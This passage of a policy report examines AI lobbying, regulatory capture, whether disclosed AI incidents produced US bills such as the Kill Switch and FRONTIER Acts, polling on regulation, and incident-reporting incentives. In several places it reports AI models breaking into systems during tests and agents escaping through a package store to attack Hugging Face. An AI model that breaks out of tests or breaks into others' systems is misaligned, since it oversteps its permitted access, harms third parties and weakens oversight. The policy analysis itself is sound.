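Kahn argues that safety rules don't have to destroy competition, since San Francisco regulates its restaurants closely and still has more than 3,000. The comparison is somewhat too reassuring, because opening a restaurant doesn't require a billion dollars' worth of computing power. Amodei thinks that the need for computing power tends to concentrate economic power in AI, and that open models only partly counteract this. Regulation would add to this existing concentration, which makes its own effect hard to measure and gives legislators more reason to keep that effect small.

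### Which side the companies lobbied on

If the leading labs expected strict rules to protect them, we would expect them to have lobbied for such rules. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is based on 17 interviews with policy experts, held in early 2024, about what the industry wanted and how it tried to get it. None of the experts worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

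Most of them worried that companies would obtain weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed using regulation to affect competition, and two of those doubted that it was happening. One, an economist, said that building regulatory barriers made no sense when a training run cost a billion dollars. The other said that developers were not yet seeking protection because their products were not commercially successful, a reason that no longer holds. A former congressional staff member suggested a subtler strategy, in which large companies have their existing practices written into law so that competitors must match them. This would cost the large companies almost nothing, as in Salop and Scheffman's example of a product standard.

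The interviews record informed opinions from before any of the American frontier laws existed, so they cannot show what companies did later. Wei and colleagues also collected figures on lobbying. The number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, and industry employed 85% of them. Industry accounted for 77% of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI that year.

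These numbers show that companies had far more access than their critics, but the numbers don't show what the companies asked for. American lobbying reports state how much a company spent in total and which bills it discussed, but not which side it took. Wei and colleagues add that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) notes that companies that dominate a technology also gain influence because officials who know little about it turn to them for advice.

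On particular bills, the leading labs mostly opposed the strictest rules. The Signal (2024) describes heavy lobbying by Google and OpenAI against SB 1047. Andreessen Horowitz announced in 2023 that it would support candidates who shared its opposition to "misguided regulatory policy". Two years later, it and OpenAI's president helped fund the campaign against the RAISE Act's sponsor.

Anthropic has been more willing than the others to support binding laws. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but later accepted milder laws. This fits a plan to shut out competitors less well than it fits Newman's account of the packers, who also fought a harsh bill and backed one more favorable to them.

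The packers wanted the 1906 law to cover their small competitors, and it did. California's legislators instead raised SB 53's revenue threshold, which exempted more companies. OpenAI and Google welcomed that change, which suggests they were not trying to burden startups.

### Exemptions, interests and merit

Size thresholds weaken, but do not defeat, the argument that regulation entrenches large firms. They exempt university laboratories and most startups, but the open-weight developers that compete most directly with closed labs are often well funded and may exceed the thresholds. A threshold based on capability could cover even those with little revenue, such as Z.AI.

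Even without regulation, companies can also use safeguards against competitors. According to the Stimson Center, Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with a safeguard that passed suspected distillation attempts to a weaker model without notifying the user. Anthropic did notify users when it downgraded requests about hacking or biology. Researchers complained that the hidden safeguard hindered open-source work, and within two days Anthropic apologised and made it visible.

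Opponents of regulation also have commercial interests that can distort a law, and an unjustified exemption is regulatory capture just as an unjustified licence is. Wei and colleagues' interviewees described how Cédric O, a former French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral, lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted Mistral from some requirements. One expert also described attempts to weaken the Act through a broad definition of open source.

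Some people support a rule for the public's sake, and others because they expect to profit from it. Economists call them Baptists and bootleggers, after the two groups that gained from American bans on Sunday alcohol sales. The same company can have both motives. The R Street Institute applies the idea to AI, and argues that when advocates keep legislators focused on potential harms, lobbyists find it easier to shape the resulting rules to suit their clients. This is a good reason to read the details of a bill closely, but it does not show that the harms are imaginary.

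Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, seems to accept this. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, he says that many views about AI safety are "very genuinely held". But he also says that OpenAI and Anthropic are commercially vulnerable and should not be allowed to form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke, who studies AI governance at King's College London, finds it suspicious that the labs called for a slower pace just as cheap Chinese models were undercutting them. She thinks the labs have both safety concerns and "commercial anxiety".

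This kind of suspicion is useful mainly for deciding where to look. A legislator who rejected the cattle programme in 1917 because the packers wanted it would have been right about their motives but made a terrible decision. If a lab proposes a test, legislators should ask whether the lab already passes it, what it would cost a competitor, who would choose the testers, and whether a cheaper rule would prevent the same harm. The answers would matter just as much if a university had proposed the test.

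## Whether disclosed incidents change policy: the evidence

Critics who accuse AI companies of publicising incidents to win favourable rules assume that incidents produce rules. Political scientists have studied that connection in other fields since the 1980s. They have found that a disaster often gets legislators talking about a subject, but changes the law mainly when someone already has a proposal ready.

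### Policy windows and focusing events

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon asked why the US government takes up some subjects and ignores others. He drew on 247 interviews from the late 1970s with officials, congressional staff, lobbyists and researchers who worked on health and transport. He concluded that three things develop largely independently: the problems people notice, the proposals specialists work out, and politics, including elections and the national mood. A "policy window" opens when a new problem or a political change lets advocates bring all three together, and it usually closes quickly. Advocates who succeed usually already had a proposal and were waiting for a problem to attach it to.

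In November 2026, a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive raised new questions about chip sales to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers responded by trying to add chip export controls to the annual defence bill, using provisions from four bills they had already introduced.

Kingdon doubted that a disaster could usually put a subject on the agenda by itself. It also had to, for example, confirm something people already suspected or come soon after similar events. Thomas Birkland examined this more systematically in *After Disaster* (1997). He defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at about the same time. He compared how much attention earthquakes,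 hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents received in Congress and the news. He also coded testimony at congressional hearings by who spoke and whether they defended or attacked existing policy.

The amount of damage did not explain which disasters led to law. Hurricanes were frequent and destructive, but no organised group was pressing for better preparation, so Congress mostly discussed relief money. Scientists and engineers wanted earthquake research and safer buildings, and Congress passed a law on earthquake hazards in 1977, six years after the San Fernando earthquake in California. Organised groups disagreed about the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Opponents of nuclear power considered it proof of the danger, the industry pointed out that the plant had contained most of the radiation, and Congress remained divided.

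The Exxon Valdez oil spill of March 1989 had the clearest effect. Congress had been arguing about liability for oil spills since the mid-1970s, largely over whether federal law should override stricter state laws. It passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990, 17 months after the spill, and left the state laws in place. In his later book, *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland extended the work to aviation security and terrorism, and warned that a law passed soon after a disaster does not show that anyone has learned what caused it.

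AI policy resembles both the nuclear and the oil cases. Supporters and opponents of regulation each claimed the Hugging Face attack as evidence, much as both sides did after Three Mile Island. The FRONTIER Act also raises the question that held up oil legislation for years, whether federal law should override state law. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, is rewriting it to override only weaker state laws. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes.

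### Five disclosures and the bills that followed

The table counts days from each disclosure to the first bill with some link to it.

| Disclosure | Who disclosed | Model | Days to first bill | Was the text older? | Law by early December 2026? | Open weights restricted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, November 13, 2025 | Anthropic | Closed | 8, but the link is doubtful | Probably | No | No |
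| Mythos Preview's hacking ability, April 7, 2026 | Anthropic | Closed | No bill clearly linked; executive order after 56 | No | No; voluntary review | No |
| Fable 5 jailbreak, June 12, 2026 | Amazon, privately to officials | Closed | 41 (AI Kill Switch Act) | No | No; temporary export controls | No |
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 16 and 21, 2026 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Closed | 7 after the first notice, 2 after the second (AI Kill Switch Act and FRONTIER Act) | Yes, both | No | No |
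| Other break-ins during tests, from July 30, 2026 | Anthropic, then Meta and Google | Closed | 55 (Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act) | Unknown | No | No, though the bill would restrict them |

The two July bills were the fastest response to the disclosures because drafts of both already existed. Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) puts the bill's introduction too early in its headline, since Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran did not introduce the Kill Switch Act until July 23.

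The June export controls are a more plausible origin for the Kill Switch Act, because the draft came a month after them. In *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) cited them as proof that emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure. If that was his original reason, the bill began partly as a reaction to the government's actions, and he found a more vivid argument for it in July.

The incident spurred lawmakers who were already nervous about AI hacking to push for mandatory testing and incident reports, according to POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). But Moran had introduced his incident-reporting bill the month before.

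The history of the FRONTIER Act is similarly mixed. Between the June draft and the July bill, its sponsors cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported in June that an aide to Trahan had promised a version requiring companies to do whatever their outside verifiers considered necessary to reduce catastrophic risks, but the bill as introduced only lets the verifiers recommend changes. The sponsors had seven weeks to revise the draft, so most of these decisions probably came before OpenAI's announcement.

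The summer's incidents mainly drew attention, as Birkland's work would suggest. Members of Congress sent letters, recruited co-sponsors and promised investigations. In November, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to quickly assess the causes of future incidents and advise Congress on its response. Lau and colleagues also list AI companies' disclosure of incidents among the subjects Democrats plan to investigate when they take control in January.

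None of the disclosures led to a restriction on open weights. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), a CNBC report from August, Lieu said his bill as written would not affect open-weight models, though they might become "part of the alert system" later. The most serious push to restrict open weights followed the release of Kimi K3 rather than a safety incident.

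These incidents had little influence on existing frontier AI laws. The California and New York legislatures both passed their bills before Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign. Illinois acted later but mostly followed the same model.

### What five cases cannot show

Five cases are too few to estimate how much a disclosure changes the chance of a law. They aren't independent, since OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to look for its own incidents, and they are the cases that attracted attention. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgians want government to regulate AI; most oppose data centers* (2026), the AI Incident Database had recorded more than 260 incidents worldwide in 2026 as of October. Many involved harms unlike a model breaking out of a test, but the total suggests that few incidents of any kind lead to a bill.

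July 2026 is especially hard to interpret because Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, the same day that Moonshot released Kimi K3. Officials then had two new reasons to worry about AI: American models had attacked a company, and a Chinese model had nearly caught up with the American ones. A congressman who called for action in late July might have been reacting to either, or to the approaching election. Comparing the weeks before and after July 16 cannot separate these causes.

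It is also too early to conclude that the July incident will not lead to a law. Less than five months have passed, and even after the Exxon Valdez spill, a law took 17 months. A fairer test would follow many incidents for several years and compare hearings, news coverage and bills before and after each one, as Birkland did for natural disasters. There seems to be no such study of AI incidents yet.

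### Public opinion before and after July

An incident might also change policy by changing what voters want. The polls show little sign of this, mainly because so many people already wanted regulation.

The best comparison comes from Quinnipiac University, which has repeatedly asked Americans whether AI will do more good or more harm in their daily lives. The share answering "more harm" rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), published on September 30, put it at 53% after the summer's incidents. The large increase therefore came before July. However, the question only covers daily life, and someone could be alarmed by the attack on Hugging Face without expecting AI to harm them personally.

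Other comparisons are rougher but also show little movement. *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It* (Weimer, 2026) cites an Economist/YouGov poll from late May and early June in which about three-quarters of respondents thought AI incapable of making ethical decisions. In YouGov's survey of July 25 to 27, days after OpenAI's announcement, 73% did not trust AI to make such decisions, and 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly (YouGov, 2026). In January, Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) reported that 6 in 10 registered voters thought the use of AI was moving too fast. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) puts the figure at 64% of adults in October. These polls asked different people slightly different questions, so a gap of three or four points isn't evidence that opinion changed.

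The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. But both polls came after the July disclosures, and the margin of error was three points. In the meantime, an Anthropic researcher had resigned over the risk of human extinction and AI companies had called for a slowdown, so even a real increase could have had other causes.

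Two surveys came close to providing a cleaner test. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked a representative panel the same core questions twice in 2026, but the second round ended on July 19, two days before OpenAI identified its models (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The results would be a good baseline for a third round. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* found that 59% of 5,154 adults wanted strict regulation. The fieldwork ran from July 5 to August 1, so comparing people interviewed before and after July 21 might reveal a change, but the university announced only the combined result.

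Support for specific rules was already high, so it had little room to grow. CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, found 78% in favour of letting the government audit AI programs already in use, up from 77% in 2024. Support for testing programs in advance had barely changed from 81%. An incident could still make voters care more about a view they already held. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll from November in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The question combined the two subjects, so some of those voters may have been thinking mostly about the effect of data centres on their electricity bills.

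Many people may not have heard about the Hugging Face attack. The research firm Engagious ran focus groups in which liberals and conservatives reacted to a speech about AI risk. In the first round, in late July, the speech cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which did not persuade conservatives. In August, the firm replaced the warnings with the story of the attack. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and that most participants had not known about the incident.

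That result is suggestive, but it did not come from a controlled experiment. Engagious also changed other parts of the speech, including an acknowledgement that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and its summary gives no figures for the effect. A survey experiment would randomly assign people to read about either the attack or something else, then ask both groups about the same policies. None of the polls described here did this, so they cannot show how much a report of an incident changes support for regulation.

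### The 86% who want an off switch

When Rep. Ted Lieu and Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act, Lieu's office cited polling in which 86% of voters "support requiring this exact kind of guaranteed shutdown capability". Lieu repeated the number in his August article. The figure comes from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters recruited from opt-in panels.

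The institute conducted the survey on June 10 and 11, before the Hugging Face attack and the export controls on Anthropic, which came on June 12. The 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 6% disagreed. The institute acknowledges in its report that the question "did not specify a mechanism", so the result cannot show support for the "exact kind" of shutdown in the bill, under which the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to turn off its model.

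The format probably also inflated the number. People tend to agree with a statement when a pollster offers no argument against it, and few would object to an off switch in principle. When the same survey asked about federal oversight in eight other ways, support ranged from 59% to 78%. A majority may well support Lieu's bill, but nobody has measured how large that majority is. By coincidence, Quinnipiac's September poll also found 86% support for requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slows development.

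### Why a company might keep quiet

Congress can react only to incidents it learns about, and companies have good reasons not to report them. Publishing an incident gives regulators, competitors and potential plaintiffs information that a less candid company keeps to itself. Greg Casar demanded logs from OpenAI and Anthropic after both had published accounts of their incidents. A developer that had never looked for such incidents would have had no such logs to hand over.

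Companies can also benefit from disclosing incidents. A House committee praised Anthropic for reporting the espionage campaign, and a company that speaks first can explain what happened in its own words. Sometimes a company has little choice but to disclose, as with OpenAI in July.

A legal duty to report incidents removes the disadvantage of being the only company to report them. But it works poorly if a company thinks nobody will find out, or if reporting would hurt it more than the likely penalty for not reporting. The Kill Switch Act has the second weakness because a reported incident would give Homeland Security grounds for an emergency order. A company unsure whether an event had to be reported would have a strong reason to decide that it didn't.

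Aviation deals with this problem by treating accidents and near misses differently. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

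In 1976 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA started a confidential system for reporting near misses. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes their names and warns the industry about hazards. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Airlines must notify the National Transportation Safety Board of an accident immediately, and the board can use subpoenas to investigate.

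Removing names from AI incident reports would not hide much, because only a handful of companies train frontier models. Anyone who read that a thousand agents had escaped through a package store would guess which developer was involved. Regulators would instead have to protect companies by keeping reports confidential and reducing penalties for those that report promptly. The confidentiality of SB 53 reports may encourage candour, but it leaves the public dependent on what companies choose to publish. A reasonable compromise would keep near misses confidential at first and require a public account when a model harms or breaks into somebody else's systems.

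It would also help to send near-miss reports to an agency that cannot punish the developer, as aviation does, and let another agency investigate serious cases. The United States tried something similar for cybersecurity in 2022, when it created the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board had no subpoena power, and no law guaranteed its existence. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members while they were investigating Chinese hacking of American telephone companies.

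### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Employees can report what their company does not, if they can do so without losing their jobs. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

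The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what information the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. A company that gives an evaluator access still has legitimate secrets, including security details that could help an attacker. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, employees who do not know exactly what the three did wrong may respond to the dismissals by telling evaluators as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce that risk by publishing clear rules on what its staff may discuss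 with evaluators.

Legal protection for people who report dangers is limited. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing serious risks when they report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the authority to address it. It does not cover outside evaluators such as METR. The June draft of the FRONTIER Act protected whistleblowers across the industry, but its sponsors removed those protections from the bill they introduced in July. Keeping them would probably not have lost many votes, since 68% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans in the AI Policy Institute's survey supported protecting whistleblowers at AI companies. Congress could restore the protections and extend them to evaluators that developers engage, while still allowing companies to punish employees who pass secrets to a competitor.
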